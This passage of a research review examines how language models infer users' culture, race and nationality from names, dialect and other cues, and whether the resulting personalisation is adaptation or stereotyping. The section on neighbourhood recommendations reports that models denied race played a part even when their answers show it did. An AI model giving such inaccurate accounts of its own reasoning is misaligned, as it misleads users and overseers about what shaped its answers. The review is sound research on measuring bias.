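The most direct evidence on cultural background comes from a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or Spanish to messages written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated the fault in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of the model to describe its activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. If the reconstruction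 is close, the description should have captured much of what the activations contain.

In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a non-native speaker whose first language was "really" Russian. The message mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five conversations they examined, each involving a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language well before the model wrote in it.

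The cause was faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. The model may have learned to infer a Russian user from slight traces of translation, or it may have learned to expect a Russian reply after such traces without representing anything about the user. The descriptions favour the first explanation, but they are known to contain invented details, and an expected Russian reply could easily be misdescribed as a Russian user. The case shows that the reply's language could be read in advance, and it is plausible but unproven that what was read was about the user.

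### From hints to film recommendations

Information can also be readable in a layer where it has no effect on the model's output. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examined how models infer a user's expertise. Probes could read the inferred expertise in early layers, but changing it affected the output only past the middle of the network. An attribute stated outright did not show this delay. Researchers testing whether a model uses what it infers could therefore miss the effect if they intervene only in early layers.

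In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le tested five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on matched dialogues with and without hints about the user. Each dialogue ended with a request for five films. The hints suggested that the user belonged to one of nine groups: Black, Asian or White users, men or women, and four age groups.

The researchers compared plot summaries to measure how much the cued list of films differed from the neutral one. They also counted the films in the cued list associated with the group, such as *Black Panther* for Black users, and subtracted the number in the neutral list.

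To find the right layers, they ran the neutral dialogue but replaced the activations at one layer with those from the cued dialogue. If the model then began its answer much as it had in the cued dialogue, that layer carried the effect of the hints. At the ten most influential layers, they calculated the size of the difference between the two dialogues:

s = ‖A_cued − A_neutral‖ / ‖A_request‖

Each A is the vector of activations at the last position before the answer, and the bars denote the vector's length. Dividing by the length of the vector for the film request alone makes different layers comparable.

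If these activations carry the personalisation, dialogues with a larger s should produce larger changes in the films. They did for the strongest hints. When the hints suggested that the user was Black, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the model and the measure. The highest correlation, 0.87, was for Asian users with Llama 3 8B, but it is the highest of about 80, and many of those for adolescents and adults were close to zero. Correlations were generally weak where the films had hardly changed, as one would expect.

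Hints that the user was White didn't significantly change the recommendations of any of the five models. The models may already recommend by default the films they would recommend to a White user. Alternatively, the hints may have been too weak, or the list of "White" films, which centred on westerns, country music and small-town America, may have been too narrow to detect a change. The comparison of plot summaries didn't depend on that list and also detected no change, which makes the first explanation more likely.

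### Two hints at once

Users belong to several groups at once. When Yan and colleagues combined hints about two attributes, such as race and gender, the recommendations changed by 28 to 38 percent less than the sum of the two separate changes.

The two signals combined more simply inside the models. The researchers approximated the activation difference for the combined dialogue with a weighted sum of the differences for the two single-attribute dialogues. For race and gender in Llama, the average weights were 0.84 and 0.80, whereas plain addition would give both a weight of 1. Across all models and attribute pairs, the weighted sum recovered about 65 percent of the combined difference, compared with 44 percent from one attribute alone, so the models appear to keep both signals.

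The change in the films may be smaller because each list has only five places. If hints about race would replace three films and hints about age another three, the two together can't replace six. The result is a reason not to predict how a model will treat, say, an elderly Nigerian woman by adding up separate tests for age, nationality and gender, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model weighs her attributes against each other.

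### Removing the signal

Correlation alone can't show that the activations cause the change in films, so the researchers tried to take the signal out. They averaged the activation differences for an attribute to get a direction v of length 1, and altered the activations h while the model wrote its answer:

h′ = h − α(v·h)v

The product v·h measures how much of the signal is present. With α = 1, the formula removes that amount. With α = 5, it subtracts five times as much, which leaves a signal four times as strong as the original in the opposite direction.

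Removing the direction for race at α = 5 lowered the share of race-associated films in Qwen3 8B's recommendations by 9 to 13 percentage points, or roughly half a film per list. Removing a random direction of the same size had almost no effect. Telling the model to ignore race worked less well, and in Mistral such instructions sometimes moved the recommendations further towards the stereotype. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 points.

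This is the study's best evidence that models use the signal. The largest effects came at α = 5, where the intervention removes the original push towards the group's films and also pushes the model away from them. The evidence would be stronger if exact removal had produced the largest effects.

It was also hard to remove one attribute without affecting another. In Mistral, removing the direction for gender cut gender-associated films by 17 points and left race-associated films almost unchanged. In Qwen3 8B, films associated with race and with age fell together. Of 18 attempts, seven significantly reduced the targeted films, and only three of those did so without affecting the other attribute's films.

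The experiment doesn't show that the signal is about the user. Someone who mentions Kwanzaa, an African American holiday, may get films about Black Americans because the model has inferred the user's race, or because the conversation has turned to Black American culture. Yan and colleagues say that their design can't separate these two explanations, and they don't claim that the model infers an identity first.

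They also did not test nationality, which researchers have studied much less. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* probed the nationality of a writer whom the model was told to imitate, not that of the user. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a way to trace guesses about the user, which can include country of origin, back to individual neurons, but its worked example is about gender, with the model taking a gym-goer for a man. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, the features for particular countries in the early layers of Gemma 2 9B mostly respond to words such as "Indian", which could describe a restaurant as easily as a user. The steering vectors of Veselovsky and colleagues do change answers to suit a country, but they came from prompts that stated where the user lived.

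### When the country is known

CultureLens, the test of social norms by Arif and colleagues, names the country where a situation takes place. It can therefore show whether cultural information inside a model guides its advice, but not whether the model has a picture of the user, since the user could be a tourist in that country.

The researchers measured how far naming each of the 75 countries moved the models' activations. Naming the United States moved them least in all three models. Naming a country also tended to improve the advice more when it moved the activations further, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. The researchers conclude that a model given no country already behaves as if the country were the United States.

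Small movements might have a simpler cause, such as how often a country's name appears in the training text. But the advice shows the same pattern. When no country was named, the advice matched local norms 22 to 26 percentage points more often in five English-speaking countries than elsewhere. Naming the country reduced this gap to 7 to 9 points.

Arif and colleagues then examined how a false claim about local customs overrides a model's knowledge. A probe of the model's activations could predict, before the model had written a word, whether it would resist the claim. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5, the probe scored 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.92 for Qwen. A classifier based on the words of the prompt scored between 0.65 and 0.68, so the activations clearly contain information that the word-based classifier missed. Chen and colleagues' probes needed the same kind of comparison.

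The false claim took effect mostly in a few layers. Blocking access to it in four of Llama's 32 layers had 73 percent of the effect of blocking it in every layer, and blocking it in six of Gemma's 48 layers had 86 percent.

Blocking the claim could have improved the advice by making the models more cautious. To check this, the researchers separated the situations by whether a model gave the right advice when it saw only the country. For Llama, blocking the claim mostly restored knowledge it already had. In situations where Llama was right from the country alone, it kept to that advice 26 percent of the time after reading the false claim and 89 percent of the time when the claim was blocked. Where it had been wrong, blocking the claim raised the share of correct advice only from 7 to 14 percent.

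Training Llama on correct advice about each country improved its answers when the prompt named only the country, but it then resisted false claims only 6 percent of the time, down from 17. When the training also included false claims for the model to correct, resistance rose to 85 percent, and it was just as high for countries left out of the training. A measure of how well the model's activations separated false claims from true ones also rose, from 0.69 to 0.95. But when the prompt stated a real local custom, the share of advice that followed it fell from 93 to 87 percent.

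## Adapting to a culture and stereotyping a person

A model that infers that a user is Korean might give a price in won or suggest kimchi stew for dinner. The price in won is almost certainly useful, but the user may or may not want the stew. A model adapts to a user's culture when it serves a need the user has, and stereotypes the user when it merely offers what is typical of the group.

A generalisation can be true of a group and still be a poor guide to one of its members. For example, most Koreans eat kimchi, but knowing this is little help in predicting what a particular Korean wants to eat tonight.

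### From units to careers

Units are among the easiest things to adapt to a user's culture. Nearly everyone in France reads temperatures in Celsius, so a model that has correctly recognised a user as French will almost always be right to use Celsius.

Public holidays are almost as easy to adapt to when the question is about the calendar. A user in India who asks whether the banks will be open on 26 January needs to know that they close for Republic Day, whatever the user thinks of the occasion. But if the user asks how to celebrate the next holiday, the answer depends on their religion, their region and whether they like crowds. A plan for Diwali would suit many Indian users but not all.

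For questions about dinner, differences within a country matter more than differences between countries. For career advice, salaries and professional licences depend on the country, so a nurse in India and a nurse in Britain need different information. But which career would suit someone depends on their abilities and interests, and steering an Indian user towards software because many Indians work in it would be stereotyping.

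One way to compare these cases is to split up the variation in what people need:

total variation = variation between groups + variation within groups

If a model guesses from the average of the user's group instead of the average of all users, its mean squared error falls by the variance between groups, and the variance within groups remains. For units of temperature, nearly all the variation is between countries. For the cultural values that Taras and colleagues studied, only about 20 percent of the variation is between countries, so a model that used every country's exact average would still have about 80 percent of the error.

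The harm a wrong guess can do also matters. A user can see an unwanted dinner suggestion and ask for another, but someone whose list of careers leaves out engineering may never notice the omission.

### What a name adds

In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of cultural assumptions based on names. They used Facebook data to find the 30 most popular first names in each of 30 countries. They told four open models "My name is [name]", then asked for suggestions about food and drink, clothing, or traditions and rituals. All the questions were in English because the language of a question would itself have been a strong cue.

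Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged whether each response leaned towards a given country, paying most attention to the first suggestion. Models favour some countries even without a name, so the researchers subtracted that default:

bias = rate with a name − rate without a name

For example, if 12 percent of responses lean towards Korea when the user has a Korean name, and 2 percent do when no name is given, the bias is 0.10.

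The results changed between the preprint of March 2025 and the version published that November, and people still quote the older figures.

| | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest effects in Llama | Korean and Russian names, about 0.4 to 0.5 | Korean and Japanese names |
| Countries with negative values | Ireland, Brazil, Philippines | Switzerland, Canada, Sweden |
| Clothing, without and with names | 0.071 and 0.121 | 0.001 and 0.05 |
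| Traditions, without and with names | 0.061 and 0.098 | 0.061 and 0.098 |
| Accuracy of the judge | 95% | 91% |

Both versions report strong effects for East Asian, Russian and Indian names. The rise for clothing is about five percentage points in both, but the starting point changed, so the "roughly 70% increase" that Pawar and colleagues reported in the preprint is a poor way to describe it. The figures for traditions may be left over from the preprint, because they are identical in both versions even though the default rates elsewhere fell sharply.

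The published version still concludes that Irish, Brazilian and Philippine names lead to more generic answers, which doesn't match its results. In the table of individual names, those shared with Ireland or Brazil mostly led to suggestions from those countries in about 3 to 4.5 percent of responses, compared with about 1 percent or less for Canada. Negative bias values mean little in any case. A rate can't fall below zero, so the bias can't be lower than minus the default rate, and the published default rates average only 0.009 to 0.018, depending on the model.

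Names had no visible effect on most responses. Across all names, about 5 percent of responses leaned towards a culture associated with the name, but the published bias reached 0.2 to 0.35 for a few countries, including Japan, Korea and India.

The judge was wrong on 9 percent of the 300 responses that two doctoral students had labelled, but this doesn't necessarily make an effect of five points too small to detect. The rate of 0.001 for clothing without names implies that the judge almost never flagged those responses by mistake. It might do so more often when a response opens with "Hello Hiroyuki", and it was slightly less accurate when its instructions drew attention to greetings.

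### Questions that ask for a tradition

It is harder to say whether a positive score is bad. Nine of the 14 clothing questions ask for something traditional, such as which traditional outfits to consider wearing to a wedding. Answering these well requires assuming some tradition, and a user's name is a reasonable clue to which one. Without a name, a model can only list outfits from several countries, which explains why the default for clothing is so low.

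Only two of the 38 questions about food and drink use the word "traditional". Most are like "What are some easy recipes for beginners?", and a beginner called Takashi may not want Japanese recipes. Pawar and colleagues found that the word "tradition" was associated with disproportionately high bias when the prompt contained a name. They acknowledge that the large rise for clothing may therefore come from how the questions were worded.

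The score doesn't distinguish the two kinds of question. It also counts some varied responses as leaning towards a culture. In an example from the judge's instructions, a list that starts with laksa and goes on to pasta counts as leaning towards Singapore because laksa comes first, although a list with one local dish and several others hardly stereotypes the user.

### Universities and neighbourhoods

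Choosing where to live or study matters more than choosing what to cook. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) asked seven models to recommend American universities, or neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. The study examines race in the United States rather than users' countries, but it comes closer than most to separating what users want from who they are.

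The researchers generated about 120,000 requests, varying test scores, budgets and other preferences. Some requests contained no sign of the user's race. Others hinted at it through dialect or by mentioning something associated with a group, such as an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. The rest stated it, as in "keep in mind, I am Black", which also asks the model to take race into account. If models adapted only on request, the hints would not change their responses.

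For each list of recommendations, the researchers calculated the average share of residents or students who belonged to the user's race. Stating a race raised this share a great deal for Black, Hispanic and Asian users. Mentioning an organisation or activity associated with that race raised it less, but consistently. Dialect had a small effect that was only sometimes statistically significant.

The models then answered a second question: "Did my race influence your recommendations?" When users had stated their race, models nearly always answered yes, unless the user was White. When users had only hinted at it, models answered yes at most 7.7 percent of the time. The next table gives the average percentage of Black residents in the neighbourhoods recommended to Black users.

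| | No sign of race | Model said race played no part | Model said race played a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 15.9 | 35.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5 | 17.1 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9 | 12.4 | 46.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3 | 17.8 | 46.8 |

If the denials were accurate, the first two columns would match. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that the models obscure the influence of race, and they want chatbots to disclose it. The numbers do show that the denials are unreliable. Some may still be true in a narrow sense, because a model may respond to the topic without inferring anything about the user, as with film recommendations. A language model can't simply look up why it gave an answer. It generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, so a false denial may not be an attempt to hide anything.

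The descriptions of neighbourhoods are more clearly stereotyped. Among users who differed only in dialect, Hispanic users received more recommendations described as "chef-friendly", and Asian users received more described as "foodie-friendly". The researchers picked out the words most associated with each group, so some odd contrasts would turn up by chance, but this one serves no obvious need.

A model can give a stereotyped answer even when a user asks it to consider their race. When users said they were Black and asked for relevant places, Llama 3.1 70B recommended the same few neighbourhoods, which were home to only 7.8 percent of the three cities' Black residents. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figure was over 50 percent. Veselovsky and colleagues similarly found that stating a country made stories more stereotypical.

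### Names in ChatGPT

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of real conversations, but it is now mainly of historical interest because its newest models date from 2024. The researchers worked at OpenAI and could replay real ChatGPT requests with a different name stored in the chatbot's memory. At the time, ChatGPT had access to a user's name in about 15 percent of chats.

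In one example from a public dataset, a user asks for "5 simple projects for ece". The abbreviation can mean electrical and computer engineering or early childhood education. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95 percent of the time when the user was called Anthony, but only about half the time when the user was called Ashley.

GPT-4o compared pairs of responses and judged whether giving one to, say, a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype. Chance alone would sometimes give Ashley the education projects and Anthony the engineering ones, so the researchers subtracted the rate of the opposite pattern:

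score = rate of stereotyped pairs − rate of reversed pairs

OpenAI's public summary of the work, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), reports a harmful stereotype rate of about 0.1 percent overall, and up to about 1 percent in some areas for older models. The researchers found no significant difference in answer quality between groups.

These figures are most reliable for gender, where GPT-4o and human raters agreed about the direction of the stereotype 90 percent of the time. They agreed only 42 percent of the time when comparing Hispanic and White users. The study used common American names sorted into four racial groups, so it doesn't show what happens to a user called Olga or Takashi.

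The rate of 0.1 percent is also compatible with the much higher rates Pawar and colleagues found. They counted any lean towards a culture, and they chose questions where culture might affect the answer. Eloundou and colleagues counted only harmful stereotypes, in requests of every kind, including many about code and mathematics. Suggesting sushi to Takashi would count in the first study but probably not in the second.

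### Newer tests

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested GPT-5.2 and two small open models on health, salary and legal questions whose right answers don't depend on the user's race or gender. For example, two software engineers in Seattle with the same experience should get the same salary advice, even if a note in the chatbot's memory gives one's name as Tyrone and the other's as a name more common among White Americans.

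Across the questions, a typically Black name and a typically White one shifted the answers in almost exactly the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99. The type of cue mattered much more than the race it signalled. When two different cues, such as a name and an explicit statement, signalled the same race, the correlation averaged only about 0.66.

The direction of the bias could change with the type of cue. In eight of nine combinations of model and topic, at least one type of cue produced a bias in favour of Black users and another produced a bias in favour of White users, by more than chance would explain. If the direction found with most cues is taken as correct, a researcher who tested only one type would have got the direction of the racial difference wrong about a third of the time.

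Names may have a small effect partly because models often don't infer the user's race from them. When asked, GPT-5.2 identified the user as Black for 9 to 36 percent of typically Black names, depending on the list, compared with 99 percent of explicit statements. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six types of cue on seven somewhat older models and also found that highly explicit cues produced larger differences between groups than implicit ones.

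The same seems to hold for nationality. *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) replaced stated nationalities with typical names in a standard test of bias, which reduced stereotyped errors but did not eliminate them. In *Invisible Filters* (2025), names that suggested an Indian candidate's region or caste had no significant effect on how four models scored job interviews, though with 400 data points the study could have missed a small effect.

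These studies all concern decisions and judgements, where a name should make no difference and usually makes little. They are weak evidence about questions on dinner or clothing, where a model has more reason to use a name. The results on those subjects still come from models released in 2024 or early 2025, so it is uncertain how large the effect is today.

### The case for local suggestions

Some users want a model to take their background into account even when they haven't asked it to. Someone planning a wedding may be pleased to get ideas from their own tradition without having to explain it. In a milder example from OpenAI, users with female-sounding names who asked for a story got female protagonists more often, which some people would welcome and others would not.

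Ignoring a user's background doesn't produce a neutral answer either. Pawar and colleagues found that when users gave no name, the suggestions came disproportionately from a few countries, including the United States, Türkiye, China and Italy. A model that disregards names gives everyone this mixture, which suits some users better than others.

Kantharuban and colleagues make the same argument about race. White users got much the same recommendations whether or not they mentioned being White. With GPT-4o, the average recommended university was about 78 percent White when the request gave no sign of race, and 79 percent for White users. Users of other races had to reveal more about themselves to get a list that reflected their background.

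This is partly because most people in the country are White, which leaves less room for the White share to rise. The neighbourhoods are better evidence. About a fifth of the people in the three cities are Black, but without a cue the four models in the table recommended neighbourhoods where only 9 to 12.5 percent of residents were Black. In the lists that the models gave Black users while saying race had nothing to do with them, the share was 12 to 18 percent. By this measure, the lists that race had apparently influenced were closer to the actual population than the supposedly neutral lists made without a cue.

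The influence could still be harmful. American banks and governments long kept Black residents out of many neighbourhoods, and a chatbot that steers people by race could help preserve that segregation. But the example shows that we can't tell which answer was biased from a difference between groups alone.

### Can a measurement tell them apart?

Suppose two users named Ji-woo both type "What should I have for dinner?" and both get a recipe for kimchi stew. The first is delighted, but the second grew up in Lyon and has never cooked Korean food. Because the messages and replies are identical, any score based on them alone must also be identical, so it cannot distinguish adaptation from stereotyping here, however accurate the judge.

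Tonneau and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing questions where the user's group can't affect the right answer, so any systematic difference in the answers is unjustified. CAPRI, the test of units and currencies, avoids it by using questions where nearly everyone in a country needs the same answer. Neither approach works for a question like what to make for dinner, where culture can affect the right answer but people in the same country may need different ones.

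Another approach is to compare models' answers with those of individual people. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 people's answers to 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The study tested how well seven models matched these answers, first with no information about the person and then with a profile giving age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status.

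With the profile, five of the seven models matched people's own answers better. For GPT-5.1, the average correlation rose from 0.584 to 0.613. But for 81 percent of people, the model's answers were closer than the person's own to the typical answers of their group. Answers from another real person in the group would be closer about half the time. The researchers conclude that models gain accuracy by stereotyping.

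A model that answers close to the centre of a group is stereotyping in a sense, but it may also be guessing well. If it knows only a few facts about someone, such answers will have the smallest errors on average. They will also be closer to the centre than those of almost everyone in the group, since few people are typical in every respect. Measuring closeness to the centre therefore can't distinguish a careless stereotype from the best estimate that the profile allows.

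A model's answers can move away from the group without moving closer to the person's own. Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profile with a conversation about careers or investments that GPT-5 had written to fit it. The share of people for whom GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the centre fell to 32 percent, which the researchers take as a sign that dialogue preserves individuality. But the correlation with people's own answers also fell, to 0.539 after the conversations about careers and 0.574 after those about investments, both lower than when the model had no information about the person. The invented conversations probably revealed little about what the real respondents believed.

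Researchers could instead ask people directly. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), 200 participants from Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States read about social situations and said both what they would do themselves and what most people would consider appropriate. A model's advice can then match the norm, the person's own choice, both or neither. Which of these matters still depends on the request. Someone who wants to avoid offending their host needs to know the norm, but someone choosing how to spend their own birthday doesn't.

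What users want can follow a stereotype. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026) examined companion chatbots designed to portray a particular race, and one Asian participant expected an Asian companion to be more polite. A chatbot that met this expectation might get a good rating for repeating a stereotype, so user satisfaction alone isn't enough to distinguish adaptation from stereotyping.

Researchers can run a more limited test without surveying anyone by stating the user's preference in the message. If Ji-woo writes "I'm bored of Korean food" and the model still suggests kimchi stew first, it is putting the group's typical preference ahead of the user's own. Repeating the test with many names and preferences would show how readily a model drops a group-based guess, but not whether users who hadn't stated a preference would welcome that guess.

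## Users assigned the wrong culture

A model that suggests kimchi stew to a Korean user who dislikes it has stereotyped that user. If the user is French and the model suggests the stew because it inferred that they are Korean, it has misidentified them. The two replies may be identical, but the errors need different remedies. Telling the model the user's real background should correct the misidentification, but it won't correct the stereotyping, because the model already has the right background in that case.

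Models can stereotype people even when given their correct background. When Zhong and colleagues gave models people's true profiles, the answers still moved towards what was typical of the group. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took about 1,300 social-media posts about distress or self-harm and added one sentence to each, disclosing an identity such as being an immigrant. Several of the six models then more often attributed the distress to hardships presumed to affect immigrants and other marginalised groups, although the writer had not made that connection.

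The two mistakes are harder to tell apart when the user has some tie to the group. If a model labels a user called Ji-woo, who was born in Lyon to Korean parents, as "Korean", it is wrong about the user's country but may be right about the family.

### Cues that point to the wrong place

The users in this table are invented, but each stands for a common situation.

| User | Cue | What a model might wrongly use |
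|---|---|---|
| A Pole who has lived in Dublin for ten years | Mentions going to school in Gdańsk | Polish tax rules |
| Someone who grew up in both Mexico and Texas | Mixes Spanish and English | One country for every question |
| A Canadian on holiday in Japan | Mentions a flat in Toronto | Canadian tipping customs |
| A Briton with Indian grandparents | Is called Priya | Prices in rupees |
| A Brazilian who learned English at a British school | Writes "colour" and "fortnight" | British idioms and prices |
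| An Austrian looking for a flat | Writes in standard German | German tenancy law |
| An American helping a neighbour from Lagos | Pastes in the neighbour's letter | Nigerian institutions |

The Pole, the Mexican American and the Canadian each have ties to more than one country, and which country matters depends on the question. The Pole may want recipes from Gdańsk but needs Irish rules for a tax return. For someone abroad, even a correct guess about where they come from can lead to bad advice. The scenarios in *Whose Norms?* include an Indian man invited to a private sauna in Finland. When people judged such scenarios, the country where the scene was set was the main influence on whether they favoured following the local norm. A model that correctly recognised the man as Indian would still advise him badly if it applied Indian etiquette to the Finnish sauna. However, the scenarios state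 both countries, so they don't test whether a model can work out which one applies.

Priya, the Brazilian and the Austrian give cues that are their own but fit many other people better. Miao and colleagues suspected a similar problem with their Brazilian users, whose cues may also have suggested other Latin American countries.

Canadians who write in English can also get answers meant for Americans. Wang and Suresh cite a 2026 report in the magazine *CanadianSME* about accountants who had to correct AI-generated advice that applied American tax rules to Canadian taxpayers. They also cite a guide to British employment disputes that warns of chatbots using another country's law and missing tribunal deadlines. These are anecdotes, and the chatbots may have defaulted to American rules without inferring anything about the user. The taxpayer can't tell which happened and has to notice the error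 either way, which is hardest for recent arrivals who don't yet know the rules.

### Why rare backgrounds produce so many mistakes

Suppose that a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 50 are Irish. The model labels 90 percent of the Irish users as Irish, and wrongly gives the same label to 5 percent of everyone else. These invented rates sound good, but they produce the following result:

| | Irish | Not Irish | Total |
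|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled Irish | 45 | 47.5 | 92.5 |
| Not labelled Irish | 5 | 902.5 | 907.5 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the roughly 93 users with the label are Irish, or 49 percent. The model makes few mistakes per person, but there are 19 times as many people about whom it can make them. In general,

P(Irish | label) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of users who are Irish, s is the share of Irish users whom the model labels correctly, and f is the share of other users whom it labels wrongly. If 30 percent of the users were Irish, as they might be for an Irish bank's chatbot, the same model would be right about 89 percent of the people it labelled. With only 50 Irish users, it would have to mislabel no more than 5 of the other 950 to be right nine times in ten.

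The model correctly identifies the culture of 94.75 percent of the 1,000 users, just below the majority baseline of 95 percent. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would choose the baseline, which gets every Irish user wrong. Kimi K2.6's habit of guessing the most common groups also leads to errors about users from less common ones.

More evidence helps if it is independent. Among these users, the odds of being Irish start at 1 to 19. The label multiplies them by 18 (90 percent divided by 5 percent), to 18 to 19. If the user then mentions a "hot press", and Irish users do so twenty times as often as others, the odds rise to 360 to 19, a probability of 95 percent. An Irish first name alongside an Irish surname adds much less, because parents with Irish surnames are more likely to choose Irish first names wherever they live.

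The mislabelled 5 percent of users would be concentrated in particular groups, such as Scots who say "wee" and Americans called Murphy. More than 30 million Americans report Irish ancestry, while Ireland has fewer than six million people, so someone with an unmistakably Irish surname can easily have never been there. These users would get the wrong answer repeatedly. This matters because Pawar and colleagues found that names sway models' suggestions for some countries.

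### When cues contradict what the user has said

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested whether models keep using a user's stated background when the rest of the conversation suggests another group. The study predates Neplenbroek's work on real conversations and used three small open models that are now old (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B). It defined groups by age, gender, socioeconomic status and race. It didn't include nationality, so its four American racial categories (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) come closest to cultural background.

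The researchers built 14,000 conversations from templates. Each begins with a greeting, which may state the user's group, and continues with six requests for advice or recommendations. Every request mentions a food, drink, hobby or character trait. A user might say that miso soup is their favourite food and ask what else to try. Most of the 404 items associated with a group came from social-science articles, and the researchers added a few neutral ones, such as bread and water. In the hardest conversations, the greeting states one group but all six requests suggest another.

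At four points in each conversation, the researchers measured what the model assumed:

- A linear probe, trained on the greetings, read the user's group from the activations. It could also answer "no information".
- The researchers completed the sentence "I think the race of this user is" with each group and checked which ending surprised the model least.
- The user asked directly, "What is my race?"
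- The user asked five indirect questions, such as a request for a story about attending a festival from their own culture. The researchers counted which groups the answers named.

The next table shows how often (%) two of these measures indicated an Asian user by the end of conversations in which the user had not stated a race.

| | Probe, neutral items | Probe, Asian-associated items | Indirect answers, neutral items | Indirect answers, Asian-associated items |
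|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 7.4 | 98.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Llama | 0 | 24.6 | 2.1 | 25.8 |
| OLMo | 0 | 0 | 2.9 | 4.5 |

Which model looks worse depends on whether we use the probe or the answers. Gemma's activations changed far more than Llama's, but Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop when asked for the festival story. The answer counts are probably too low because they include only answers that name a group. Gemma sometimes chose a fitting festival, such as Lunar New Year, without naming a group.

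Asking the chatbot directly wouldn't have revealed the assumption. When asked "What is my race?", the models almost never named the group that the items suggested.

When users stated their race, Gemma's probe identified it correctly in nearly all the neutral conversations but often misidentified it when the items suggested another group. It classified White users who mentioned Asian-associated items as Asian 68 percent of the time and as White 32 percent. It classified Black users who mentioned Hispanic-associated items as Hispanic 74 percent of the time. Items associated with White people had little effect, and the probe still classified 97 percent of Black users who mentioned them as Black. Llama retained stated races better, except for White users.

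Users would have seen much less of this. Gemma named only the wrong race in at most 7.4 percent of its answers to indirect questions, and for most combinations of groups it almost never did. More noticeably, it named the right one less often, which would have looked to users more like forgetting than a mistake. When asked directly, it gave Black users their stated race 72 percent of the time after a neutral conversation, but only 18 percent after one with Hispanic-associated items. Gemma made more errors about gender, naming the wrong one in 8 to 26 percent of its answers to indirect questions.

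There is some reason to distrust the probe. In neutral conversations that didn't mention age, it classified the user as a child every time for Gemma and about 90 percent of the time for Llama. A probe trained on one-line greetings evidently doesn't always work on longer conversations. This is unlikely to explain the results for stated race, since the same probe identified race almost perfectly when the items were neutral. But the 68 percent figure is not a reliable measure of how often Gemma "believed" that a White user was Asian.

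### Whether the mistake can be corrected

The models in this experiment didn't correct their wrong guesses in later turns. Users stated their group once, at the start, and in the contradictory conversations everything they said afterwards suggested a different one. No user objected to a wrong guess, so the study doesn't show whether an objection would have worked.

The nearest evidence comes from users' accounts. Participants in *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026) found it laborious to keep clarifying their backgrounds and correcting chatbots' assumptions. Some said the chatbot had lost details they had given moments earlier. These accounts don't show how common such problems are, but they suggest that users may have to correct a chatbot more than once.

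Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried steering the models towards the group the user had stated, using the probe's weights as the steering vector. Despite the contradictory items, the stated group was then the least surprising to each model in more than 77 percent of conversations, and for many groups in all of them. The models' answers also named that group more often. When the steering was too strong, the answers became repetitions of the group's name.

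The method worked much less well when the user hadn't stated a group. Pushing the activations towards "no information" generally made the model name the stereotyped group *more* often when answering indirect questions. So the intervention helps when the correct group is already known, but then a reminder in the prompt might work just as well. Naming the stated group more often isn't necessarily an improvement, because a user who has mentioned being White may not want every answer to bring it up.

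### Unusual preferences and other people's preferences

*PersonaMem-v2* tests a related weakness over much longer histories. It contains 1,000 simulated users who reveal their preferences while doing something else, such as asking a chatbot to polish an email. The model must later choose or write the reply that suits the user.

The researchers had a model invent a preference for a user, then showed it the preference alone and asked what sort of person would hold it. The preference counted as stereotypical if the guess resembled the user, and anti-stereotypical if the guess contradicted who the user was. An anti-stereotypical preference therefore suggests the wrong sort of person, much as a White user's love of miso soup does.

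| Type of preference | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 48.9% |
| Neutral | 41.6% |
| Anti-stereotypical | 33.0% |

These figures pool six OpenAI models from 2025, including three versions of GPT-5. The researchers removed questions that a chatbot could answer without seeing the conversations, so guessing from the question alone can't explain the gap. More likely, the models' assumptions about people decided the answer when a long history contained only faint evidence. GPT-5 also generated and checked the data, so "stereotypical" here means typical according to a model closely related to the ones tested. That may have made the gap larger than it would be for preferences that people regard as typical.

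The models did worst when they had to distinguish other people's preferences from the user's. They scored 17.5 percent on these cases, compared with 42.1 percent when the preference was the user's. The margin of error is a wide 11.7 points either way, but even the top of that range is well below 42 percent. These cases arise when a user pastes in someone else's message or makes up an example to test the chatbot.

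The test concerns preferences rather than countries, but the model faces the same problem when the American pastes in a letter from a Nigerian neighbour. If the chatbot keeps a memory of its users, the mistake could outlast the conversation. A model that records details from the letter as facts about the user might suggest Nigerian banks weeks later, with nothing on the screen to explain why.

### Bicultural and code-switching users

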